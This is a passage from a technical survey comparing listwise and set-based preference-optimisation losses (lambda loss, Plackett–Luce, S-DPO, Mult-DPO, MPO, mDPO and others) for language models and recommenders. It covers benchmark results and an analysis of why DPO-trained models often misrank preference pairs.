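| Hinge | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Logistic (DPO on all pairs) | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| List-MLE (Plackett–Luce) | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
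| Lambda | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

Plackett–Luce does no better than all-pairs DPO, which is a plain sum over pairs. It ties in one column and is slightly behind in the other three, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all four. The lambda loss scores highest in all four columns. Its lead over all-pairs DPO is clearest on Anthropic-HH, at 3.1 points under PaLM 2. On TL;DR, its lead under PaLM 2 is only 1.2 points, and the intervals overlap.

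The T5-XXL columns warrant caution because the same model labelled the training data, selected the checkpoint to keep from each run, and judged the result. It agreed with held-out human preferences 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue. It also gave all-pairs DPO a win rate of 91% on Anthropic-HH, compared with 45% from PaLM 2, so its absolute figures are probably far too high. But both judges ranked the losses in the same order on that task, which makes the comparison between losses more reliable than the win rates themselves.

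The softmax loss does surprisingly badly for a listwise method. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that it suits sparse labels, such as clicks on search results, where most documents get zero, whereas their labels are dense. Each comparison divides one point between two responses, so the labels of eight responses add up to about 4. Even a response certain to beat all the others gets a target share of only about 23%, compared with 12.5% for an average one. The loss therefore stops widening the gaps between scores while they are still small.

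Liu and colleagues also replaced, in turn, each part of the lambda weight (the difference in gains and the difference in discounts) with a constant. Either replacement gave worse results on both tasks than the full weight.

### Larger models and human judges

The lambda loss kept a small lead when the model being trained was T5-XXL. PaLM 2 rated the lambda-trained model's summaries above the target text 83.8% of the time, against 82.4% for all-pairs DPO and 82.0% for Plackett–Luce. On dialogue, the figures were 69.8%, 68.8% and 68.8%, so the lead over all-pairs DPO on that task fell from 3.1 points to 1.0.

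Human raters also compared outputs from models trained with these three losses side by side and chose the best, or stated no preference. For the small model's summaries, they chose the lambda loss 40% of the time, all-pairs DPO 19% and Plackett–Luce 16%. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. These are the strongest results in favour of the lambda loss, but its lead was smaller with a larger model. For summaries by the 11-billion-parameter model, raters chose it 27% of the time and all-pairs DPO 25%. The lead may shrink further in even larger models, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

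A final test used human rankings from the OpenAssistant conversation dataset. The labels gave only the order of three responses, not how far apart they were in quality. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the win rates were 27.1% for the lambda loss, 25.5% for all-pairs DPO and 23.5% for Plackett–Luce. The validation set had 155 prompts, so the lambda loss led all-pairs DPO by about two and a half prompts, counting a tie as half a win. That lead is far too small to show that the lambda loss helps when only ranks are available.

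### More responses or a better loss?

The main comparison isolates the effect of the loss because every method was trained on eight responses per prompt. Liu and colleagues also varied the list length for TL;DR. Most losses did better with more than two responses, but only the lambda loss improved steadily as the lists grew.

Two later studies make it possible to put numbers on both effects. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, used Anthropic-HH prompts with lists of eight responses, and had GPT-4 compare their models' outputs with the dataset's preferred responses. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, built lists of eight from UltraFeedback and newly generated responses, then averaged win rates against the SFT model over four tests. Both studies included DPO on one pair per prompt, DPO on all pairs, and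 the lambda loss:

| Study and model | DPO, one pair | DPO, all pairs | Lambda loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen1.5-0.5B | 28.7% | 33.9% | 35.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen1.5-1.8B | 49.3% | 56.2% | 63.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2-0.5B | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 78.3% | 80.7% |

Using more of the list accounts for the difference between the first two columns, which is 5.2, 6.9, 1.6 and 10.9 points across the four rows. The lambda loss accounts for the difference between the last two, which is 1.7, 6.8, 0.2 and 2.5 points. Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO therefore comes without a new loss, except in the second row, where the share is about half. A developer with ranked lists should start by using all the pairs.

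More responses also require more computation, since the model has to process eight texts per prompt instead of two. Neither study shows whether using the same computation on more prompts would have worked better.

Training does not need every pair either. Zhao and colleagues also tried comparing the best response with each of the other seven, but not those seven with each other. On Mistral-7B, this averaged 79.2%, against 78.3% for all pairs, and on Qwen2-0.5B it averaged 58.1% against 58.7%. They conclude that a varied set of dispreferred responses matters more than a varied set of preferred ones. A single dispreferred response may be so bad that the model learns little from avoiding it, and a larger set is less likely to contain only such responses.

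These results all come from offline training on fixed responses. Wu and colleagues' runs with the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss suggest that longer lists may be less useful in online training.

### Optimising the ranking metric more directly

The lambda loss uses DCG only to weight pairs. Other methods maximise a smooth approximation of DCG. They usually use normalised DCG (NDCG), which divides DCG by its highest possible value for the list, so a perfect order scores 1. With the example's labels, the reverse order has an NDCG of 0.66. With labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, even the reverse order scores 0.99, so lists with nearly equal labels again have little effect.

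Zhou and colleagues call their method direct ranking preference optimisation (DRPO). It sorts responses with a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons between neighbours. An ordinary comparison either swaps two neighbours or leaves them in place, but DRPO blends the two outcomes in proportions that depend on the difference between the scores. With the steepness set to 1, the gap of 0.3 between A and B leaves a mixture of 79% A and 21% B in the first position. After all the rounds, every position holds a mixture of responses, and an NDCG computed from the mixtures changes smoothly with the scores.

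DRPO also replaces the implicit reward with a score based on the average log-probability per token, with no reference model, and adds a term that requires larger gaps between responses further apart in the ranking. On Qwen1.5-0.5B, the full method reached a GPT-4 win rate of 42.8%, against 35.6% for the lambda loss. With DPO's original score, DRPO reached 38.3%, only 2.7 points above the lambda loss, and the reported spread of each figure is more than 3 points.

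The new score had an even larger effect on PiRank, an older sorting-based loss, raising its win rate from 26.1% to 42.4%, close to DRPO's. Much of DRPO's advantage therefore appears to come from the score, so the headline result overstates the case for the method's approximation of NDCG. DRPO and the lambda loss also performed similarly on Mistral-7B. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, DRPO scored 26.5% and the lambda loss 25.3% after a correction for length. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, the lambda loss scored slightly higher, at 7.4 to 7.3.

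Zhao, Wang and Yin published a revised version of their work as *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2025). Their method, now called PPA, uses a different smooth sort, in which a temperature controls how closely the result resembles a true ranking. At a temperature of 1, the first position in the example list is 54% A, 40% B and the rest C. B's shares across the three positions add up to 1.14, so its label would count too heavily. A rescaling step brings every response's total back to 1, and removing this step lowered the win rate on one test from 64.3% to 57.3%.

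On Qwen2-0.5B, PPA averaged 60.2%, ahead of the hinge loss at 59.7% and the lambda loss at 58.8%. The four test scores for ApproxNDCG, another smooth approximation, average 58.5%, although the published table lists 59.3%. On Mistral-7B, PPA and the lambda loss were practically tied, at 80.9% and 80.7%. One of the four tests has only 80 prompts, so gaps of this size mean little.

As Zhao and colleagues lowered the temperature, their approximation came closer to true NDCG but the trained models tended to get worse, which complicates the case for optimising NDCG itself. They suggest two reasons. A close approximation inherits the flat regions of NDCG, where there is no gradient. It also enforces a strict order among good responses with nearly equal labels, which can make some of them less likely.

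The exact form of the metric seems to matter little too. Replacing the gain 2^ψ − 1 with the label itself changed PPA's results only slightly, which makes sense because the two are close for labels between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues tried four discounts in DRPO and got GPT-4 win rates between 40.4% and 43.4%, all within the reported spreads. Emphasising the top of the list and large differences in quality, as these methods and the lambda loss all do, may be more useful than copying NDCG exactly.

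Zhao and colleagues also argue that optimising NDCG corrects more wrongly ordered pairs than DPO does. Their derivation assumes that log-probability ratios are normally distributed, and they report more corrected pairs in their experiments. But PPA computes NDCG from implicit rewards, so a perfect NDCG guarantees only perfect reward accuracy. In the example list, NDCG is 1 even though C, the worst response, is the most probable.

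None of these comparisons covers recent models. The newest model Zhao and colleagues trained is Llama 3.1-8B, from 2024. Wu and colleagues used the newer Qwen3-8B but did not train DPO on every pair.

### InfoNCA and NCA: using the rewards themselves

Ranking metrics use labels to weight each pair. If a reward model or annotator has given every response a numerical reward, a loss can instead use those rewards to set a target for the size of the gaps between responses. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes two such losses, InfoNCA and NCA.

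InfoNCA starts by converting the rewards r into target shares:

w_i = exp(r_i/α) / sum over j of exp(r_j/α)

It then fits the shares of exp s to these targets with the same cross-entropy as the softmax loss. The temperature α controls how strongly the targets favour the best response. If the labels in the example are rewards and α is 0.4, the targets are 67%, 24% and 9%. At the optimum, each score gap equals the reward gap divided by α, so A should score 1 above B, and B 1 above C. As α approaches zero, the best response gets the entire target, and the loss becomes exactly DPO for two responses and the first stage of the Plackett–Luce loss for more.

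Liu and colleagues describe their softmax loss as equivalent to InfoNCA, but theirs uses the labels directly, with no exponential and no temperature. At α = 0.1, InfoNCA would give A a target of 98%, while the softmax loss gives it 60%. The poor results of the softmax loss in LiPO are therefore not good evidence against InfoNCA.

NCA sets a target for each score as well as for the gaps. Its loss for a list of K responses is

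−sum over i of [ w_i · log σ(s_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−s_i) ]

The first term raises a score and the second lowers it. They balance when s_i = log(K · w_i). With α = 0.4, the targets for A, B and C are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. The best response always has a share of at least 1/K, so its target is never negative.

This makes NCA sensitive to a shift in all the scores together, which leaves the DPO loss unchanged. At the current scores, NCA pushes A's score up and the other two down. If all three scores fell by 1, it would push them all up, A's most strongly. Chen, He and colleagues report that this sensitivity prevents the preferred response from losing probability during training.

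They tested both losses on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with four responses per prompt. With GPT-4 as judge, InfoNCA won 56.9% of its comparisons with single-pair DPO, and NCA won 59.4%. Against the same baseline, DPO with three pairs per prompt won 58.1%, and DPO with all six pairs won 48.1%. On MT-Bench, InfoNCA scored 7.63 and NCA 7.52, against 7.34 for single-pair DPO, 7.22 with three pairs and 7.38 with six. The explicit rewards therefore helped on MT-Bench, but in the direct comparisons three-pair DPO did about as well as the new losses without using reward values in its loss.

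## Preferred sets against dispreferred sets: from recommendation to general alignment

Many preference datasets contain neither a full ranking nor numerical rewards. A music service, for example, records which artist a listener played next, but not how that listener would rank the thousands of artists they didn't play. This feedback splits the items into a preferred set and a dispreferred set, with no order within either. Recommendation researchers adapted DPO to such sets in 2024, and similar losses have since appeared in general language-model training.

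### One chosen item against many

The simplest case has one preferred item and several dispreferred ones. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) proposed a loss for this case, softmax-DPO (S-DPO), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. The language model acts as the recommender. Its prompt lists the items a user has interacted with, along with a set of candidates, and it should respond with the title of the candidate the user chose next.

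Plackett–Luce can handle this data by adding up the probabilities of every ranking that starts with the preferred item. Suppose the user chose A from the example list. The ranking A, B, C has a probability of 30.1% and A, C, B has 16.5%, which makes 46.6%. This is just A's chance of coming first, because the probabilities of all possible orders of the other items sum to one. The loss is therefore the first stage of the full Plackett–Luce loss:

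L = −log [ exp s(y_w) / (exp s(y_w) + sum over dispreferred y of exp s(y)) ]

The S-DPO loss in the example is 0.764, and its gradient pushes A's score up by 0.534, B's down by 0.345 and C's down by 0.189, before multiplying by β. S-DPO divides the downward push in proportion to the exponentiated scores, so the highest-scoring dispreferred items get the most. Chen, Tan and colleagues call these hard negatives and regard the extra weight on them as a main advantage of the method. Adding separate DPO losses for A over B and A over C also puts more of the push on the harder item, but B gets 60% of it, compared with 65% under S-DPO. The difference between the methods grows as the scores spread out. If one dispreferred item scored 2 above the preferred item and another 2 below, S-DPO would put 98% of the push on the higher one, and the separate losses would put 88% on it.

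"Hard" here refers to the implicit reward, not to how likely the model is to recommend the item. C is the most probable response in the example list, yet S-DPO treats it as the easy negative because training has already lowered its probability relative to the reference model. The two meanings coincide only if the reference model gives every item about the same probability, which a model that has already learned to recommend through SFT does not do.

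Chen, Tan and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B on three datasets: music from LastFM, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads. In each test, the model had to pick the right item from a set that also contained 20 random items the user had not interacted with. This table shows how often it succeeded:

| Method | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one negative | 63.4% | 49.5% | 63.8% |
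| DPO, three negatives in separate pairs | 64.1% | 49.5% | 66.3% |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 64.8% | 52.6% | 66.6% |

S-DPO leads in every column, but its lead over DPO with the same negatives is under one point on LastFM and Goodreads. The MovieLens test set has fewer than 100 users, so the lead of about three points there is about three users. The gains over earlier recommenders, which are the paper's headline comparison, are much larger. On LastFM, the best earlier system, LLaRA, scored 45.1% and S-DPO's best result was 66.3%. But DPO with one negative reached 63.4%, so most of that improvement didn't come from using several negatives.

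Results on LastFM kept improving as the number of negatives rose from 1 to 15, the most that Chen, Tan and colleagues had the resources to test. Preference training as a whole did not improve results as reliably. With Mistral-7B on LastFM, plain SFT scored 78.3%, DPO lowered this to 74.2%, and S-DPO with eight negatives only brought it back to 78.2%.

### Several preferred items with no order among them

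Users often like more than one item. Suppose a user liked A and B but not C. Two complete rankings fit this feedback. The ranking A, B, C has a Plackett–Luce probability of 0.301, and the ranking B, A, C has a probability of 0.245. The probability of the feedback is the sum of these two probabilities, 0.546.

The order of the dispreferred items still drops out, but the order of the preferred ones does not, because each choice changes which items the next one competes against. Ten preferred items have 3,628,800 possible orders. In *Mult-DPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent formula with 2^k terms for k preferred items, which means 1,024 terms for ten items but more than a million for twenty. In the example, the formula gives 1 − 0.289 − 0.354 + 0.189 = 0.546. The two subtracted terms are the chance that C beats A and the chance that C beats B. Both include the case where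 C beats both, so the chance of that case is added back once.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on the exact probability is infeasible, but this may be too pessimistic. Their own derivation passes through an integral over a single variable, which they did not try to approximate numerically. Doing so would take an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to k.

Their method, Mult-DPO, replaces the successive choices with independent draws. Imagine drawing two items from the example list, with chances of 46.6%, 34.5% and 18.9% for A, B and C, and putting the first item back before drawing the second. The chance of drawing A and B once each is 2 × 0.466 × 0.345 = 0.321. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

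L = −sum over preferred y of log [ exp s(y) / sum over all y' of exp s(y') ]

This needs only one term per preferred item. Zhu and colleagues prove that the draws never give a higher probability than Plackett–Luce, because an item that goes back into the pool reduces the chance of drawing the items still to come. The Mult-DPO loss is therefore an upper bound on the exact loss (1.14 against 0.61 in the example, with the constant included). If P and D are the total exponentiated scores of the preferred and dispreferred items, the gap between the two losses is at most (k − 1) · log(1 + P/D). This limit is tighter with harder negatives, which increase D, but it loosens as successful training raises P/D.

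Mult-DPO is the softmax loss from LiPO with labels of 1 for preferred items and 0 for the rest, apart from the constant and a factor of k. That loss performed poorly in LiPO, but Liu and colleagues thought it would suit sparse labels, which recommendation data has.

The loss is lowest when all the preferred items have the same score. At the current scores it pushes B up by 0.310 and A by only 0.069. If A's score rose to 1.0, its share would be 61%, and Mult-DPO would push it back down even though the user liked it. Zhu and colleagues accept that their method works best when the preferred items are interchangeable.

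They tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, using Goodreads, a larger MovieLens dataset and Reddit conversations in which several people recommend films or other items. The models had to rank the whole catalogue, and the table shows NDCG for the top five places. BigRec is a recommender trained only with SFT, and "all pairs" means the DPO loss summed over every pair of one preferred and one dispreferred item:

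| Model and dataset | SFT (BigRec) | DPO, one pair | S-DPO | DPO, all pairs | Mult-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, Goodreads | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| 0.5B, MovieLens | 0.066 | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| 0.5B, Reddit | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.110 |
| 3B, Goodreads | 0.111 | 0.087 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| 3B, MovieLens | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
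| 3B, Reddit | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.104 | 0.115 | 0.137 |

All-pairs DPO is the fairest comparison for Mult-DPO, since both methods use the same sets. Mult-DPO is ahead in every row, by 0.003 to 0.022. The standard errors are 0.002 to 0.0035, so the smallest leads could be noise, but the lead on Reddit is too large for that. Reddit conversations also have the most preferred items, which is where one would expect a set-level loss to matter.

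The SFT column (BigRec) shows that DPO can do worse than supervised fine-tuning in recommendation. DPO on one pair does worse than BigRec in all six rows, and S-DPO does worse in five. Mult-DPO does better than BigRec in four rows and is level with it on MovieLens.

Zhu and colleagues also extended the loss to star ratings by contrasting each rating group with all lower-rated groups. On MovieLens, this raised the smaller model's score from 0.065 to 0.073, a larger gain than Mult-DPO had over all-pairs DPO on the same data. If ratings are available, keeping them seems to matter more than choosing between those two losses.

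### Sums and averages over groups

Other methods treat each set as a unit. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (MPO; Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) sums the exponentiated scores in each set, giving P for the preferred set and D for the dispreferred set, and uses the loss −log(P / (P + D)). With A and B preferred to C, P / (P + D) is 0.811, which is the probability that the annotator's first choice comes from the preferred set. This is higher than the Plackett–Luce figure of 0.546 because only one preferred response has to beat C.

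*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses averages instead. Its loss, mDPO, is −log σ(average preferred score − average dispreferred score). A and B average 0.25 and C scores −0.5, so the margin is 0.75 and the loss is 0.387.

Both losses can be low while a preferred response still scores below a dispreferred one. Suppose two preferred responses score 2.0 and −0.6, and a dispreferred one scores −0.5. The average margin is 1.2, which looks healthy, but one of the two pairs is in the wrong order. This table shows how each loss would push the three scores:

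| Loss | Preferred, at 2.0 | Preferred, at −0.6 | Dispreferred, at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | +0.076 | +0.525 | −0.601 |
| Plackett–Luce, summed over orders | +0.019 | +0.521 | −0.539 |
| Mult-DPO | −0.730 | +0.872 | −0.142 |
| MPO | +0.066 | +0.005 | −0.071 |
| mDPO | +0.116 | +0.116 | −0.231 |

The gradients of all-pairs DPO and the exact Plackett–Luce loss concentrate on the pair in the wrong order. MPO barely corrects that pair, because the response at 2.0 already makes the preferred set the likely winner. mDPO uses an average, so it pushes both preferred responses equally, whatever their scores. Mult-DPO corrects the error but also pushes strongly against the better response.

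Averaging over the dispreferred items has a similar weakness, since one hard negative among fifteen gets only a fifteenth of the downward push. DMPO, a recommendation loss from 2024, contrasts one preferred item with the average of several negatives. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, it scored below S-DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset.

The average makes more sense when the label applies to the group rather than to its members. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking a model for a random digit. Nobody prefers 3 to 7, but a varied group of answers is better than one full of sevens. If the preferred group is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and the dispreferred group is 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, then at the start of training the updates to 3 and 5 cancel, the probabilities of 1 and 9 rise, and the probability of 7 falls. Random pairs from the two groups would give the same update on average at that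 point, so the advantage of using groups is initially less noise. The methods differ more later in training, because mDPO weights the whole group by its average margin while ordinary DPO weights each pair by its own margin.

A small group gives only an estimate of the average over everything a model might write. Wang and colleagues show that this biases the mDPO loss, because the sigmoid is not linear. For a variant with a squared loss, they can remove the bias exactly by subtracting the contribution of sampling noise. In a simulation, this correction mattered mainly for small groups. They trained Llama 3-8B on about 3,000 pairs of groups of random numbers, and also ran experiments on genre variety in stories and on gender and race bias in generated images. They report that group comparisons increased diversity and reduced bias more than single comparisons did, and were more robust to wrong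 labels.

MPO is designed for ordinary chat training, where a reward model or annotator has scored several responses to each prompt. Gupta and colleagues count responses above the mean score as preferred and the rest as dispreferred. A weighted version, W-MPO, adds a multiple of each response's distance from the mean to its implicit reward inside the loss. With the labels 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 from the LiPO example, A is preferred, B and C are dispreferred, and A and C are both 0.4 from the mean. At a multiple of 1, C's share of the downward push rises from 35% to 45%, but the upward push on A falls from 0.534 to 0.475 because the added term makes A look further ahead than it is. The weighting therefore doesn't strengthen the push on every response far from the mean, although the paper's description suggests that it does.

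On UltraFeedback, the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| MPO, one preferred response | 15.2% | 17.3% |
| MPO | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| W-MPO | 20.3% | 20.1% |

W-MPO's lead disappears on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of difficult prompts, where it scored 12.8 and 18.5 on the two models and DPO scored 12.7 and 18.5. The paper reports a bigger gain when the model generates its own training responses, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaching 49.0% on AlpacaEval 2 against 40.3% for DPO. However, Gupta and colleagues took that DPO figure from an earlier paper, so the DPO model may not have been trained on the same responses or labels. None of these comparisons includes DPO trained on all pairs.

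### Unchosen does not mean disliked

All these losses treat the dispreferred set as worse, but in recommendation it usually contains items the user never saw. The user might love a film they haven't rated. Such false negatives do the most damage when the model scores them highly. If the user would have liked B as much as A, S-DPO still gives B 65% of the downward push, while a loss that counted B as preferred would push it up.

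Random sampling keeps the risk low. LastFM has 4,606 artists in the S-DPO experiments, so 15 random negatives will rarely include many that a given listener would have chosen, which may be why performance kept improving up to 15 negatives. Choosing hard negatives raises the risk, because an unseen item with a high score is more likely to be a good recommendation. Zhu and colleagues tried this on Goodreads by drawing new negatives at the start of each epoch, mostly from items the current model scored highly, and Mult-DPO's results improved.

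This is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the test also counts unseen items as wrong answers. It therefore wouldn't penalise a model that learned to avoid good books the user hadn't seen. Measuring that harm would require showing users the rejected items and asking what they thought of them, which none of these recommendation studies did.

False negatives may also matter in chat data. The version of MPO with one preferred response puts every other response in the dispreferred set, including good ones, and it did worse than full MPO on both models. It also had fewer preferred responses to learn from, so false negatives are only one possible cause.

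Developers who can write their own negatives have more control. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to follow instructions with many constraints. Some are subjective, such as "in an encouraging tone", and a program can check others, such as valid JSON. The dataset has about 31,000 instructions in Chinese and English. For each one, a language model writes a preferred response to the full instruction and a dispreferred response to each of three altered versions. The first version drops half of the subjective constraints, the second drops all of them, and the third reverses their meaning.

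STAIF trains on these four responses with the same loss as S-DPO, then uses reinforcement learning for the constraints a program can check. Hong and colleagues compared models trained with one negative and with three, first testing them after the preference stage alone. On IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, using three negatives instead of one raised the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint from 76.3% to 79.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 76.5% to 80.1% for Tulu3-8B. On the harder IFBench, the share rose from 34.0% to 38.4% and from 31.6% to 35.0%, respectively. After reinforcement learning, the gains were still 2.0 to 2.9 points.

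Each figure comes from a single run, but the gains appear on every measure and both models. They show that using three negatives helped, but not that the softmax loss was the reason, because the experiment had no DPO model trained on all three pairs. The construction can also still produce false negatives, since a model that wasn't given the request for an encouraging tone may write in one anyway. The three alterations also suggest an order, from a response that misses some constraints to one that contradicts them all, which this loss doesn't use.

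### The cost of extra negatives

With 15 negatives, the model processes 30 texts as separate DPO pairs but only 16 under S-DPO, because S-DPO processes the preferred item once instead of 15 times. A careful implementation of all-pairs DPO could do the same.

In recommendation, the extra texts add little computation because the prompt is long and each item is only a short title. Zhu and colleagues process the prompt once and reuse the result for every candidate, and they found that Mult-DPO took about as long to train as DPO on one pair. By their formula, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and titles of 10 tokens, going from 2 candidates to 16 increases attention computation by only 14%. For chat, with a prompt of 100 tokens and responses of 500 tokens each, going from 2 responses to 8 makes attention computation almost four times as large.

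Extra responses may still be worthwhile. Gupta and colleagues compared MPO and DPO on Mistral-7B after equal training time, and MPO was ahead at every point they measured. It also did better with a quarter of the training data than DPO did with half. This resolves a question that the studies of longer lists left open, but only for one model, and the training time excludes generating and scoring the extra responses.

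## Do trained models rank responses correctly? The ranking-accuracy experiments

As the example list showed, a DPO-trained model's implicit rewards can follow the annotators' order (A, B, C) while its probabilities follow the reverse (C, B, A). Chen and colleagues measured how often real models give the preferred response the higher probability. Their percentages are dated, since they come from 2024 experiments on models with up to about 7 billion parameters, but the mathematics behind them applies to DPO at any scale.

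### Ranking accuracy before and after DPO

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of 14 open models on random samples of 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. Accuracy was below 60% on most datasets, even after a correction for length. The exception was a synthetic dataset, on which most models scored above 90% with the correction.

The survey included two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, both before and after DPO. Each cell below gives ranking accuracy from raw probabilities, then from per-token averages:

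| Dataset | Zephyr, SFT | Zephyr, DPO | Tulu 2, SFT | Tulu 2, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH (dialogue) | 46.2%, 49.5% | 46.5%, 50.9% | 46.7%, 51.8% | 46.1%, 51.4% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit) | 23.5%, 43.9% | 23.4%, 42.5% | 23.4%, 44.4% | 23.4%, 45.3% |
| Alpaca Farm (instructions) | 41.5%, 54.5% | 42.1%, 54.3% | 41.9%, 53.2% | 42.1%, 53.4% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 78.9%, 94.3% | 79.6%, 95.1% | 77.8%, 94.3% | 77.7%, 94.4% |

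No figure changes by more than 1.4 points, which is within the noise for samples of this size. On UltraFeedback, where a model had to put all four responses in the right order, Zephyr's raw accuracy rose from 1.5% to 1.8%, still below the roughly 4% expected from random ordering.

Chen and colleagues often did not know which datasets these models had trained on, so they also ran DPO themselves. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic dialogues, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell steadily and the margins grew. But at the lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop training, the Pythia run they describe in most detail had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs its reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the growth in margins came from pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially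 only long after the model had begun to overfit.

### The loss needed to correct a pair

A short derivation explains why so few pairs change order. Let c be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the dispreferred response:

c = log(π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x))

The margin is then

margin = β · ( log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_l|x)) + c )

The trained model ranks the pair correctly when its own log-ratio, the first term in the brackets, is at least zero. That happens when the margin is at least βc. The loss falls as the margin grows, so the condition is the same as

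L ≤ −log σ(βc)

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. For the model to rank a pair correctly when β = 0.1, the loss must fall below 0.313 if c = 10 and below 0.049 if c = 30. If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, c is negative and the threshold is above 0.693. At c = −10, the pair stays correctly ranked unless its loss rises to 1.313.

The three pairs in the example list all start in the wrong order:

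| Pair | c | Loss now | Loss needed | Gradient weight at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 | 0.554 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| B over C | 12 | 0.437 | 0.263 | 0.231 |
| A over C | 20 | 0.341 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The pair A over C has the lowest loss of the three but is the furthest from being ranked correctly. Its log-ratio still has to change by 11, compared with 5 for A over B and 6 for B over C. The average loss is therefore a poor measure of how many pairs a model ranks correctly.

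The gradient also weakens during training. For a pair with c = 30, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.047 when the order changes. A smaller β keeps the weight higher (0.43 at β = 0.01), but the log-ratio still has to change by 30.

One possible response is to train less on difficult pairs. *FocalPO* (2025) concentrates training on pairs that the model's implicit reward already ranks correctly.

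### Even the ideal optimum can misrank a pair

Early stopping is only part of the explanation. Suppose a share α of annotators prefer y_w to y_l, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training reaches the exact optimum. Chen and colleagues show that the optimal model's log-ratio is then

log(π_opt(y_w|x) / π_opt(y_l|x)) = −c + (1/β) · log(α / (1 − α))

If 80% of annotators prefer A to C and β = 0.1, the last term is log 4 divided by 0.1, or 13.9. The reference model gives C a log-probability 20 higher than A's, so at the optimum C is still ahead by 6.1, which makes it about 460 times as likely as A. The loss on the majority's label is 0.223 at this optimum, but it would have to fall below 0.127 for the model to rank the pair correctly. The optimum would put A first only if more than 88% of annotators preferred it. With β = 0.5, 80% agreement would make the last term only 2.8.

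This result follows from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, because a moderate difference in reward may not outweigh the penalty for moving far from the reference model.

Chen and colleagues used the formula to calculate how well four preference-tuned models could have ranked the Alpaca Farm pairs, each of which has votes from four raters. They tried β from 0.01 to 10 and took the median result. The models' actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below this ideal. The gap was smallest for Gemma 7B with length correction (54% against 73%) and largest for Llama 2 7B Chat without it (40% against 99%).

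The ideal figures are probably too high. The calculation used odds of about 1,000 to 1 when all four raters agreed, but if only 80% of raters preferred a response, four of them would still all choose it 41% of the time.

Some of the raw figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, odds of 1,000 to 1 add only 0.7 to the log-ratio, yet the lowest ideal accuracy reported for Zephyr is 90%. Its reference model ranked only 41.5% of the pairs correctly, so to reach 90%, it would have to have misranked almost half of all pairs by less than 0.7. That is implausible because the log-probabilities of whole responses often differ by tens. At β = 0.1, the same odds add 69, which is enough to correct many pairs. A large gap therefore probably remains at that setting, but its exact size is doubtful.

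### Whether high ranking accuracy is desirable

The hardest pairs in the Anthropic data suggest that a model need not rank every pair correctly. In one, a user says they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The preferred response is a long paragraph of advice, and the dispreferred one is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 457.6 higher. With β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10^−20 to correct the order, and the model would have to make that exact paragraph more likely than a stock phrase of a few tokens. A chatbot does not need to do this, because it can give long, helpful answers most of the time even if any particular long answer is extremely unlikely.

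After DPO, the loss on this pair was 3.05, which corresponds to a margin of about −3. The model had therefore moved in the wrong direction even relative to the reference, which length alone does not explain.

Length correction removes much of the bias, raising accuracy on the Reddit data, for example, by about 20 points. But many corrected accuracies are still close to 50%, so length does not account for all the errors.

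Low ranking accuracy also does not necessarily mean poor output. The two responses in a pair are often texts the model would almost never write, so their relative probabilities may be weak evidence of what it does write. Conversely, a model could become very good at classifying the pairs in a dataset and still generate bad text.

Chen and colleagues found signs of this conflict when they compared ranking accuracy with win rate during DPO training of Pythia 2.8B. They measured win rate by having GPT-4 judge 500 sampled responses to training prompts. Both measures rose at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test data kept improving.

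They then varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying c by a factor k:

L = −log σ( β · ( log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_l|x)) + k · c ) )

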